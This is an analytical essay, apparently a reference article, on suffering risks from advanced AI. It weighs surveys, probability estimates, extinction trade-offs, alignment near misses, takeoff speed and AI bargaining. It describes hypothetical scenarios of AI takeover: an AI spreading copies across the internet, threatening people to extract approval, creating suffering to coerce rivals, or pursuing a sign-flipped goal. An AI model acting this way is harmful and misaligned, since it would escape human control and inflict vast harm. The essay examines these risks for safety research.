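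The same consideration can make an s-risk more likely on one definition and less likely on another. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, about civilisations that build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If such computers can produce both equally well, and slightly more people want pleasure than suffering, happiness will probably exceed suffering overall. But somebody may use the technology to create suffering, for example to extort concessions from people who care about preventing it. The argument therefore implies that a future with more suffering than happiness is less likely, but one with an astronomical amount of suffering is more likely.

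### What surveys say about extinction

There are actual numbers for extinction, mainly from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent who answered a question specifically on extinction saw one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they gave different causes or periods:

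| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The median for extinction from losing control of advanced AI was also twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random and included hundreds of people each, so the wording probably affected the answers.

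AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the first question had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. About a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of those who did. Their answers varied widely, from 1% at the 25th percentile to 25% at the 75th, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

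These answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. Opinion may also have shifted since then. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and a preference for slower progress is not an estimate of the risk.

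Prominent individuals often give higher figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, covers a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

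None of this is an estimate of s-risks. The AI Impacts extinction questions don't mention suffering, and they combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment would presumably include both an AI that kept people as well-treated pets and one that filled the universe with human minds in torment. The second case is an s-risk, so the survey figures for "extinction" may already include some s-risks.

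Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how likely it was that machines that outperform people at every task would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. They gave the worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. That option would also cover an s-risk with human victims, so the answers don't separate such an outcome from extinction. Because the question was about humanity, respondents had no clear reason to count suffering among digital minds or animals.

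Some surveys ask about conditions that could lead to an s-risk. In 2023, 73% of AI researchers said that the use of AI by authoritarian rulers to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note that respondents who gave such answers may have thought a scenario especially likely, especially bad, or both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A cruel and lasting dictatorship could lead to an s-risk, but it would also need the technology to create astronomical numbers of victims and a reason to do so.

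### Why an estimate might be low

The simplest reason to think s-risks are unlikely is that hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering, and most people want the future to go well. DiGiovanni adds that most goals an AI might have would make it indifferent to suffering. Even AIs that threatened each other with suffering would have a reason to compromise, because carrying out the threats would leave them all worse off.

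People have also become better at preventing suffering. DiGiovanni points to long-term improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and to the growing range of beings that people care about. If future people are willing and able to remove severe suffering, much of it may disappear without special effort today.

Several conditions may also all have to hold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a civilisation from Earth settles space. If it does, there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, a 20% chance that somebody then creates vast numbers of them in conditions that make them suffer, and a 50% chance that nobody powerful enough steps in. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2.5% chance that all four conditions hold, although none of them is very improbable on its own.

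The estimate depends heavily on how one divides the problem into conditions. Adding two more conditions at 50% each lowers it to about 0.6%, but those conditions may not be necessary. For example, an s-risk might not require digital minds if settlers spread wild animals to other planets. The conditions may also depend on each other. Anyone careless enough to create suffering minds on a vast scale may also be too powerful for others to stop.

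### Why an estimate might be high

If there are several routes to an s-risk, each can be unlikely without the total chance being tiny. With five independent routes at 2% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The total is lower if the routes share a requirement. Suppose all five require a power that can create astronomical numbers of minds and doesn't care about them. Suppose also that such a power has a 5% chance of arising, and that each route would then have an independent 40% chance. Each route is still 2% likely overall, but the chance of at least one is now only about 4.6%, and adding more routes of this kind could never raise it above 5%. A long list of ways in which an indifferent AI might cause suffering therefore raises the total chance less than it would if the routes were independent.

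Factory farming is the most commonly cited precedent for suffering risks. DiGiovanni says that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number has risen steeply. Producers wanted cheap meat, and they and most of their customers tolerated the suffering as a side effect. Similarly, slaveholders mostly wanted labour and profit, and gave their victims too little moral consideration to stop. In both cases, a new technology or trade route allowed the harm to grow, and the victims had almost no power to resist.

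These cases weaken the argument that s-risks are unlikely because few people want suffering. People who are indifferent to suffering can still cause it when doing so is useful. The cases also show that progress for people is a poor guide to how other beings will fare, since factory farming expanded in the same decades that human health and life satisfaction improved.

The precedent has limits, however. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's argument that people who do cruel things are mostly "not evil, just lazy". If efficiency drives the suffering, better technology could end it. People keep animals in factory farms because it is efficient, so they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour.

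How far this would protect digital minds depends on what people or AIs use them for. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely if it's very easy to design workers that feel little or no pain. If it's difficult, some owners may not bother. Simulations for scientific research may be harder to make painless. A civilisation that wants to know how life evolves on other planets may need to simulate predators, disease and hunger accurately. Removing the suffering could make the results less reliable, which would give researchers a reason to keep it.

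DiGiovanni also cites a small precedent for harm by mistake. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Nobody suffered as a result. The case shows that an error can turn a goal into its opposite, but not how often such errors would survive in a much more powerful system.

Together, these considerations suggest that suffering exceeding everything in Earth's history is more likely than a future dominated by suffering. For suffering to dominate, the neglect or cruelty would have to affect most minds or be severe enough to outweigh a great deal of happiness.

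### Why there is no base rate

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down from records of millions of houses, but no such records exist for civilisations that built AI far beyond their own ability. The only known civilisation hasn't yet done so, and it can't have gone extinct already. Factory farming shows that a mechanism for large-scale suffering exists, but one example on one planet is little evidence of how often that mechanism would operate across space.

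Formulas for estimating the chance of events that have never happened are little help here. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, assumes that every possible frequency is equally likely at the start. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next *m* years. The chance of an s-risk in the next century is then 33% if we start counting 200 years ago, around the beginning of industrialisation, but about 2% if we start 5,000 years ago, with early civilisations. The rule gives the same answers for human extinction. The result depends almost entirely on the starting date, and there is little reason to think that years without advanced AI are a good guide to years with it.

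Estimates therefore depend on judgement, which can be biased in either direction, partly because of who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event gave AI-caused extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The difference may partly reflect who chose to attend, but the Harvard survey also worded the question differently and took place more than two years later. Selection could also lower AI researchers' estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

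Selection bias is a particular problem for estimates of s-risks, because so few people have studied them and most who have presumably chose the subject because they thought it important. DiGiovanni's low estimate for the worst s-risks therefore deserves some extra weight, since he wrote it for a group that works mainly on s-risks.

Vivid scenarios can also push estimates up, because a detailed story can feel more probable than it is. That may be why loss of control received the highest median in the 2023 survey. S-risks are easy to imagine in detail, partly because television and fiction offer many examples. But people may also underestimate s-risks because they avoid thinking about extreme suffering or dismiss it because it sounds like science fiction. Their totals may also be too low because they leave out routes that nobody has thought of yet.

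The way someone asks for a probability can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events as examples, a difference that could turn 5% into about 0.00001%. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they have more quantitative training. But people who call the worst s-risks "very unlikely" without giving a number could mean anything from one in a hundred to one in many millions, which would lead to very different priorities.

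## Whether preventing extinction raises or lowers the risk of suffering

If humanity went extinct, people could no longer cause vast suffering or prevent it. Making extinction less likely therefore also changes the chance of an s-risk. Knutsson analyses the two risks together partly because a measure against one may increase the other.

Whether preventing extinction raises or lowers the probability of an s-risk depends on whether an s-risk is more likely if humanity survives or if it dies out. As an invented example, suppose a project cuts the probability of extinction from 10% to 9%, and a surviving humanity has a 3% chance of bringing about an s-risk. If extinction would have left an empty universe, the project raises the probability of an s-risk by 0.03 percentage points. But if an AI would have killed everyone and then had a 5% chance of creating astronomical suffering, the project lowers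 the probability by 0.02 percentage points.

### The case for preventing extinction

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that survival is good on balance. They add up welfare across all beings, and they think nearly all the value or disvalue lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures would contain most of the beings who might ever live.

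If humanity spread into space and life there resembled life today, it is unclear whether that future would be good or bad overall. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives, and so may most wild animals, which are far more numerous. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled such a future and found that its value was positive if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if weighted by the square root of that number.

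A simplified example shows why this choice matters. If a person has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000, the person counts as much as a million insects by neuron count, but only as much as a thousand by the square root of neuron count. On a settled planet with 10,000 insects for each person, people would outweigh insects a hundred to one by neuron count, while insects would outweigh people ten to one by the square root.

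Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. They compare the values a future civilisation acts on with the values we would hold after long reflection. The two could agree, concern different things, or be exact opposites. Exact opposites are unlikely because, of the countless things an agent could want, few are the reverse of what we want. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not dislike flourishing life, just as people do not dislike paperclips.

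If future agents can get what they want, many more of them will set out to create happy minds than miserable ones. This matters because a mind built to be as happy or as miserable as possible could contain far more happiness or misery per unit of energy than a mind built to do a job. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect good futures to contain more value than bad ones contain disvalue, though they don't claim that most futures will be good.

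They also doubt that the universe would stay empty without us. Another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. Either group's values would probably differ from ours more than our descendants' would. Humanity might also discover suffering elsewhere and relieve it.

Their last argument is that work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents catastrophes short of extinction and often makes the world more cooperative. They estimate very roughly that preventing these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction.

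The character of a rebuilt civilisation could matter a great deal even to someone who cares only about s-risks. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy civilisation, with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance that the survivors eventually rebuild. Suppose also that our present civilisation has a 2% chance of causing an s-risk, and a rebuilt one would have a 3% chance because its people had learned to distrust each other. If the catastrophe happens, the chance of an s-risk is 90% of 3%, or 2.7%, so preventing it lowers the risk. If the rebuilt civilisation had only a 2.1% chance, the figure would be 1.89%, and preventing the catastrophe would slightly raise the risk. Preventing the catastrophe makes no difference to the risk if the rebuilt civilisation's chance is about 2.2%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know which side of 2.2% it falls on.

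### The replies

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that settling an empty universe looks bad on a view that gives suffering enough weight relative to happiness. They think targeted work against extinction probably looks neutral or unexciting to someone who holds such a view firmly and also has unusual values. They make an exception for extinction caused by AI.

Another reply applies even to people who give suffering no extra weight. Many people think a truly good future needs several things at once, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and knowledge. If it needs five of these, and each has an independent 70% chance of being present, only 17% of futures will have them all. Intense pain, by contrast, is very bad on its own. The many futures that lack at least one ingredient could therefore have little value by these people's standards and still contain a lot of suffering.

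Critics also doubt that people who survive the present dangers will have the values we would reach by reflection. A civilisation that spreads will tend to contain people who think spreading life is good. They could mean well and still increase suffering, for example by spreading wildlife to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance of people filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals adds, on average, as much animal suffering as one more Earth would.

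The estimate for relieving suffering elsewhere depends on the same doubt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and that if it does, future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad about them. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on goals opposed to ours. On these guesses, about 4.9% of the resources spent on both kinds of goal combined would go to relieving existing suffering and 2.5% to creating new suffering, so humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it caused.

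One critic allows a ratio of at most 10 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. At 10 to 1, the same calculation gives 4.5% for relief and 10% for new suffering, which reverses the conclusion. The two sides balance at about 20 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses, and the critic has no better data, so the calculation mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on the ratio.

The argument about aliens is also weaker than it first appears. If someone values human settlement of space at −100 and alien settlement at −150, and thinks there is a 40% chance that aliens come if humanity dies out, extinction scores −60, which is still better than −100. At that probability, alien settlement would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad as human settlement for extinction to be the worse outcome. Aliens might also arrive much later and so settle fewer galaxies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge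 that a civilisation with very different values might create less of everything we care about, good or bad.

None of these critics recommends causing extinction. Such violence would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and betray almost everyone with other values, and a failed attempt could leave a crueller world. The continuing disagreement is about how to spend limited effort. In a *Discussion Thread* from a March 2025 debate week on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, one participant thought the future of a surviving civilisation looked positive, "but not robustly so".

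### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who finds these arguments inconclusive might turn to the option-value argument, which favours preventing extinction so that later generations can make the decision. Extinction is permanent, but a surviving civilisation could still choose not to settle space. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that it could even let itself die out or, more realistically, reduce its population.

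*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019) examines Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction is valuable because it preserves our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it.

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from the thesis, Rozendal replies that an option is worth keeping only if somebody will be able to use it well. Later generations could correct a bad course only if they had both the ability and the motivation to change it. But people that capable and altruistic would probably not be on a bad course in the first place. The worst futures are more likely to come from people or machines that are powerful but unwise, or that cannot coordinate.

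Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, and illustrate the point with made-up values for settling space. They give equal chances to a future under good agents and one under indifferent agents, and equal chances to two moral views:

| Moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

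The average is −3.75. If good agents learn that preventing suffering matters most, they can decide not to settle space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option not to settle is therefore worth 2.5 units. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent agents don't want to use that option.

The option of letting future people decide is therefore valuable to someone who trusts them and is unsure only which moral view is right, but it has no value to someone who doubts that future agents will be altruistic at all.

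Lukas Gloor makes a similar point in a passage reprinted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction somewhat more important, because careful future people would know more than we do and might find suffering that only they could prevent. In the same collection, DiGiovanni warns that settlers might leave Earth before humanity had finished reflecting. Separated by astronomical distances, they could hardly coordinate to act on any new moral insight.

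Reflection may not be enough either. A commenter on the same page imagines paperclip-making AIs that carefully consider whether the clips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. This reflection would not make the outcome better for anyone else. The commenter fears that people, too, could reflect carefully and still endorse harsh retribution, or accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness.

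### Extinction caused by AI

Most of these arguments assume that nothing from Earth replaces humanity soon after it dies out. An engineered virus might kill everyone and leave nothing behind that could reach another star, but an AI able to kill everyone would probably go on to settle space.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik argues that almost any goal would give an advanced AI a reason to colonize space, if only to build larger computers and learn more. Even an AI that cared only about pressing its own reward button might expand to protect itself from aliens. An AI made to destroy humanity might build enormous computers to verify that it had succeeded. An AI that considers simple plans first and stops searching when it finds one that is good enough might be an exception.

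Tomasik expects that settling space will greatly increase suffering. He therefore prefers work on the safety of advanced AI to work on preventing extinction by viruses or nanotechnology, which could end humanity without settling space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly think that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is probably good even on the views most sceptical of preventing extinction, because the AI would spread through space anyway.

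However, this reduces s-risks only if an uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than people would with AI under their control. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could still cause suffering after everyone is dead, depending on how it pursues that goal.

An AI that spread across a galaxy might use the kinds of worker minds and scientific simulations described earlier. Its own program might also contain parts complex enough to suffer, which people who study s-risks call suffering subroutines.

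Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that minds created as tools would have whatever experiences made them most efficient. Nobody knows whether those experiences would be good or bad on balance. Evolution may have made the worst pain more intense than the best pleasure, for reasons that Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit to Carl Shulman:

- Animals try to end pain quickly and to prolong pleasure, so a painful event may have to be more intense to teach the same lesson.
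- One deadly injury can cost an animal all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating gains it as much.
- An animal that never tired of a pleasure would neglect everything else, so pleasures fade.

A designed mind need not work this way, but an accurate simulation of an evolved animal probably would. Experiments that use such simulations might therefore cause more suffering than worker machines, even if the AI ran far fewer simulations than workers. But a very capable AI might learn most of what it needed from models too simple to feel anything. Because the suffering in both cases would be a by-product, each unit of computing would produce much less of it than if someone caused it on purpose, as an AI might to carry out a threat against a rival.

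### Tomasik's scores

Tomasik tried to compare the suffering that an uncontrolled AI would cause with the suffering under an AI whose goals come from human values. He scores each source of suffering in arbitrary units, using negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented. He says the numbers are made up and the error bars are huge.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
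|---|---|---|
| Workers and subroutines that suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe or its computing power | −100 | −70 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
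| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik gives the human-inspired AI a worse score for workers and subroutines. Human empathy might lead to kinder designs, but satisfying complicated human values might require far more minds. A simulated paradise has to keep running, for example, while a finished paperclip needs no more computing. Empathy does improve the score for experiments, much as concern for laboratory animals has led scientists to reduce their pain.

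The −10 is for strange ways an uncontrolled AI might use its resources, such as searching endlessly for an undiscovered feature of physics that would serve its goal. Most would be harmless, but a few might involve vast numbers of painful simulations. The next row covers the remote possibility that an AI could create more universe to fill. Tomasik thinks people would probably want to do this too, though some might object to the suffering it would create.

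The remaining entries apply only to the human-inspired AI. Wild animals on real planets account for −0.2 and simulated nature for −3, but simulations that people value for their own sake account for −100. Tomasik doesn't expect most of these simulations to be terrible, but people might run so many that even a small proportion with violent games or neglected background creatures would matter. People are also more likely than a random AI to be sadistic. The only positive score, +50, is for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has yet imagined.

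On these figures, the human-inspired AI causes slightly more suffering. The gap is only 18.2 units, so changing a single entry can reverse the order. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired total would be −208.2 and the uncontrolled AI would be worse. The order would also reverse if unforeseen ways to reduce suffering scored +70 instead of +50, or if the uncontrolled AI's experiments scored −100 instead of −80.

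If the errors in the entries were independent and followed a bell curve, each with a standard deviation of half the entry's size, the gap of 18.2 would have a standard deviation of about 99, and there would be a 43% chance that the true order was the reverse. The errors are probably not independent, because whether subroutines can suffer affects both columns. But they are probably also larger than assumed here, since several entries concern possibilities that nobody understands.

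Magnus Vinding, another writer on reducing suffering, cites a separate judgement in which Tomasik gave a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. This leans the opposite way from the scores, but both are so close to even that they hardly conflict. They cast doubt on the claim that preventing an AI from killing everyone also clearly reduces s-risks. The scores leave out the deaths of eight billion people and the happiness a good future might contain. On most moral views, those would be more than enough reason to favour human control.

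### Near misses

Comparing only these two kinds of AI leaves out near misses, in which an AI's goals almost match human goals. Near misses might cause the worst outcomes, because an AI has a reason to fill the universe with minds only if its goals involve minds or something closely connected with them.

Tomasik discusses a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give an AI the goal of increasing happy human faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that it would fill everything within reach with molecular smiley faces. This would end humanity, but molecules can't suffer. If the engineers partly corrected the mistake by requiring the faces to belong to living, conscious people, the AI might create trillions of people and force them to smile. That outcome would be far worse, even though the AI's goal would be closer to what the engineers wanted.

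Tomasik also discusses a proposal by Ernest Davis to have an AI avoid anything that certain admirable people, now dead, would have seriously disapproved of. The AI might consult digital models of these people, and the models would be human in every way that matters. If the AI wanted their approval, it could threaten their descendants, or stimulate the brain regions that produce approval until they had seizures. An AI with no interest in human approval would have no reason to build the models.

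An AI can also learn some human values and not others. Tomasik tells a story, as a provocation rather than a forecast, in which military AIs trained like children stay loyal to their country and respect their human ancestors. They spread an empire across the galaxy without any concern for the animals and robots that suffer in the process. The result could be even worse if an AI had a detailed idea of human welfare and a simple bug reversed its sign, because the AI would then use that idea to make welfare as low as possible.

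If near misses are bad enough, work that makes AI goals more human could increase expected suffering. Suppose an AI with alien goals causes 10 units of suffering, a near miss 60 and a well-aligned AI 5 (these numbers are invented). A safety project replaces the alien AI with one of the other two. If 30% of its results are near misses, the average suffering is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5, more than twice as much as without the project. If only 5% are near misses, the average is 7.75, and the project helps. The project breaks even when one in eleven results is a near miss.

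The same scores also give a strong reason to turn a near miss into a well-aligned AI. Doing so lowers the score by 55 units, far more than turning an alien AI into a well-aligned one. The argument therefore counts against partly successful alignment rather than safety research in general. A project that begins with systems already close to human values might reduce suffering more than any other.

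It is also doubtful that suffering peaks near human values. The effect of a small difference depends on which value the AI lacks. An AI that shared every human value except the love of music would probably be harmless, while one that lacked only our dislike of pain could be a disaster. An AI with most human values would probably have some compassion. Very specific errors, such as a reversed sign, could be so rare that they add little to the expected suffering, even if each would be terrible. A well-aligned AI might also deserve a much worse score than 5 if the people who controlled it were cruel.

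The argument does establish that the kind of error matters, and that making an AI more human in most respects may not make its remaining errors less harmful. It gives little evidence about how often the harmful kinds occur. The examples are all thought experiments, apart from cases like the reversed training goal at OpenAI, which hurt nobody.

### Designs that fail less harmfully

One proposed remedy is for engineers to keep trying to build an AI that does what people want, but also to choose designs that are unlikely to cause astronomical suffering if something goes wrong. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention such "worst-case" safety research as a way to improve the future without focusing mainly on extinction.

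Some of these measures would limit the scale of the AI's plans. Tomasik suggests that an AI's planning algorithm could penalize plans that need resources from beyond Earth. If control failed, the AI might still kill everyone, but it would be less likely to settle the galaxy and create minds there. This design would reduce s-risks but do little to prevent extinction. An AI that shut itself down when it detected a serious fault would reduce both risks, as long as the fault didn't also disable the shutdown.

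Other measures guard against particular errors, and Yudkowsky has described one for a reversed sign. In his example, an AI scores a happy world at +100, an empty one at 0 and a world of torment at −100. Its designers add something harmless and easy to avoid, such as a sheet of paper with a certain code on it, and score a world full of such sheets at −1,000. While the AI works properly, it never prints the code. If a bug reverses every score, the world of torment scores +100 but the world of paper scores +1,000, so the AI fills the universe with paper instead of torment.

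The trick protects against only one mistake, and it wouldn't help if the bug reversed only the part of the goal that concerns people. An AI that could rewrite its own goals might also remove the extra rule as pointless. Engineers could also leave detailed models of human suffering out of systems that don't need them, but an AI that knew nothing about suffering would be bad at avoiding it.

Even imperfect measures could change whether ordinary safety work raises or lowers s-risks. In the example above, a near miss caused 60 units of suffering, and a project did harm if more than one in eleven of its results were near misses. If safer designs cut that suffering to 20 units, the project would do harm only if more than a third of its results were near misses.

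## The case that a fast takeoff makes prolonged suffering less likely

Tomasik's scores and the near-miss examples each concern one AI that has the galaxy to itself. If several powerful AIs existed at once, they could also threaten and fight each other, and one of them might create suffering on purpose to get its way. The main argument for a fast takeoff is that it would prevent this:

1. In a fast, discontinuous takeoff, one system gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it.
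2. That system becomes a singleton, with no rival to threaten or fight.
3. Nobody then creates suffering as a threat or in a war.

How much this matters depends on how many s-risks come from conflict. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks several agential s-risks among the largest in expectation. Taylor writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the Center is mainly concerned with suffering that advanced AI systems create deliberately during conflicts. Both the ranking and the Center's focus are based on judgement, not measurement.

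Suppose a fast takeoff has an 80% chance of ending in a singleton, a slow one has a 50% chance, and a multipolar outcome has a 4% chance of leading to astronomical suffering through conflict. The chance of such suffering is then 0.8% after a fast takeoff and 2% after a slow one. These figures are invented. In this example, a fast takeoff lowers the risk only because it is more likely to end in a singleton.

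### Tomasik's two considerations

Tomasik lists two considerations in favour of a fast takeoff. The first is the argument above, that a fast takeoff is more likely to produce a singleton, which would avert possibly disastrous conflict among AIs.

The second consideration is that a fast takeoff seems more likely to produce an uncontrolled AI. This favors a fast takeoff only for someone who prefers an uncontrolled AI to one under human control. Someone who cared only about suffering might have this preference, although Tomasik's own scores were too close to firmly support it. For anyone who prefers human control, the higher chance of an uncontrolled AI counts against a fast takeoff. Tomasik allows for exceptions, since a very careful group whose AI took off quickly might control it better than committees and messy politics would.

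Tomasik stopped expecting a fast takeoff in 2014, after a friend pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. He thinks nearly all progress in AI has come in small steps, and that going from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity would take at least years. He also agrees with J. Storrs Hall that an AI would have to outpace the entire world economy to become a world power by improving itself, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do. Tomasik thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is that digital minds could run much faster than brains and copy themselves.

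### Does speed decide how many powers remain?

A large lead doesn't make a singleton unless the leader uses it. Tomasik points out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't destroy the Soviet Union, which then built its own. The only country with superintelligence might show similar restraint. But AI would allow much closer surveillance than was possible in the 1940s, so the leader might be able to keep its monopoly without attacking anyone.

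A fast takeoff could also leave several powers. Tomasik argues that if AIs already did much of the world's work when takeoff began, any rich and technically skilled group that wasn't far behind could also use faster thinking to speed up its research. The first step of the argument therefore depends more on discontinuity than on speed.

A slow takeoff could also end with one winner. Tomasik thinks a singleton is plausible in the long run however takeoff begins. Even a human-level AI might take over the world by spreading copies of itself across the internet. Once an AI had central power, it would be unlikely to lose it from within. A human king's servants might rebel, but an AI could reprogram its servants to want to obey. A singleton based on an agreement between rivals would be less secure, and Tomasik warns that it could break down if the parties still wanted different things.

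If slow takeoffs also tend to end in singletons, the advantage of a fast one is that it shortens the period with rivals. That could still be important, because a single war during that period could be enough to cause terrible suffering. But early rivals would probably not yet control other planets or enough computers to create astronomical numbers of minds. The dangerous period begins when at least two powers have such resources, and it may be short, or never come, even in a slow takeoff.

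### Why capable agents might fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both knew how a war would end, they could agree to divide everything the way the war would have, without the destruction. The second step of the argument therefore needs an explanation of why very capable AIs would fail to make a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk made this question a focus of its work in January 2020 with Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

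One possible reason is private information. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. B thinks the two are equally likely. A strong A would expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, and a weak A would expect 30. If B offers 60, A will always accept, leaving B with 40. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects only 30 − 10 = 20. The lower offer gives B 45 on average, so B makes it, and they fight half the time. A can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would make the same claim.

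AIs might be able to prove such claims by letting each other inspect their code or weapons, but A would hesitate if B could use what it learned to win the war. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) examines agents that can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. For example, A might reveal its strength only if B had already committed not to exploit the information. Current systems don't have these abilities, so the analysis is about possible future ones.

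A second reason for war is that one side can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, so each would expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight. In a year, A will be strong enough to win nine times out of ten, and B would then expect only 10 − 10 = 0. A could promise B 45 permanently, which would leave both better off than a war now. But A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, so B attacks now. Rapid progress makes such shifts in power larger. A fast takeoff that left several powers might therefore be more dangerous than a slow one.

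AIs might be better than people at making binding promises. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests, for instance, that they could hand a task to another AI whose instructions everyone can check. This would help one AI keep its promise to another, but it would also allow both to commit too early.

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, an example the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses to explain commitment. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash. In DiGiovanni's version, two AIs each build a successor that can't accept less than 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both demands are final. The AIs could avoid this by each promising to back down if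 their demands clash, but each has a reason not to promise, because a rival that knows it will back down can safely demand more.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes another way this could go wrong. An AI that isn't ready to commit might stop listening to its rival, to show that the rival can't influence it by making an early demand. If the rival does the same, each may settle on a demand without knowing the other's. One could insist on at least half while the other insists on 70%.

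Highly intelligent AIs might still fail to reach a peaceful settlement. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues argue that there may be no single rational way to bargain. Even very capable agents could make incompatible demands because they start with different beliefs or use different reasoning shortcuts. If they can read each other's code, aggressive commitments also become more believable and therefore more tempting. These arguments are all theoretical.

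### A threat that fails

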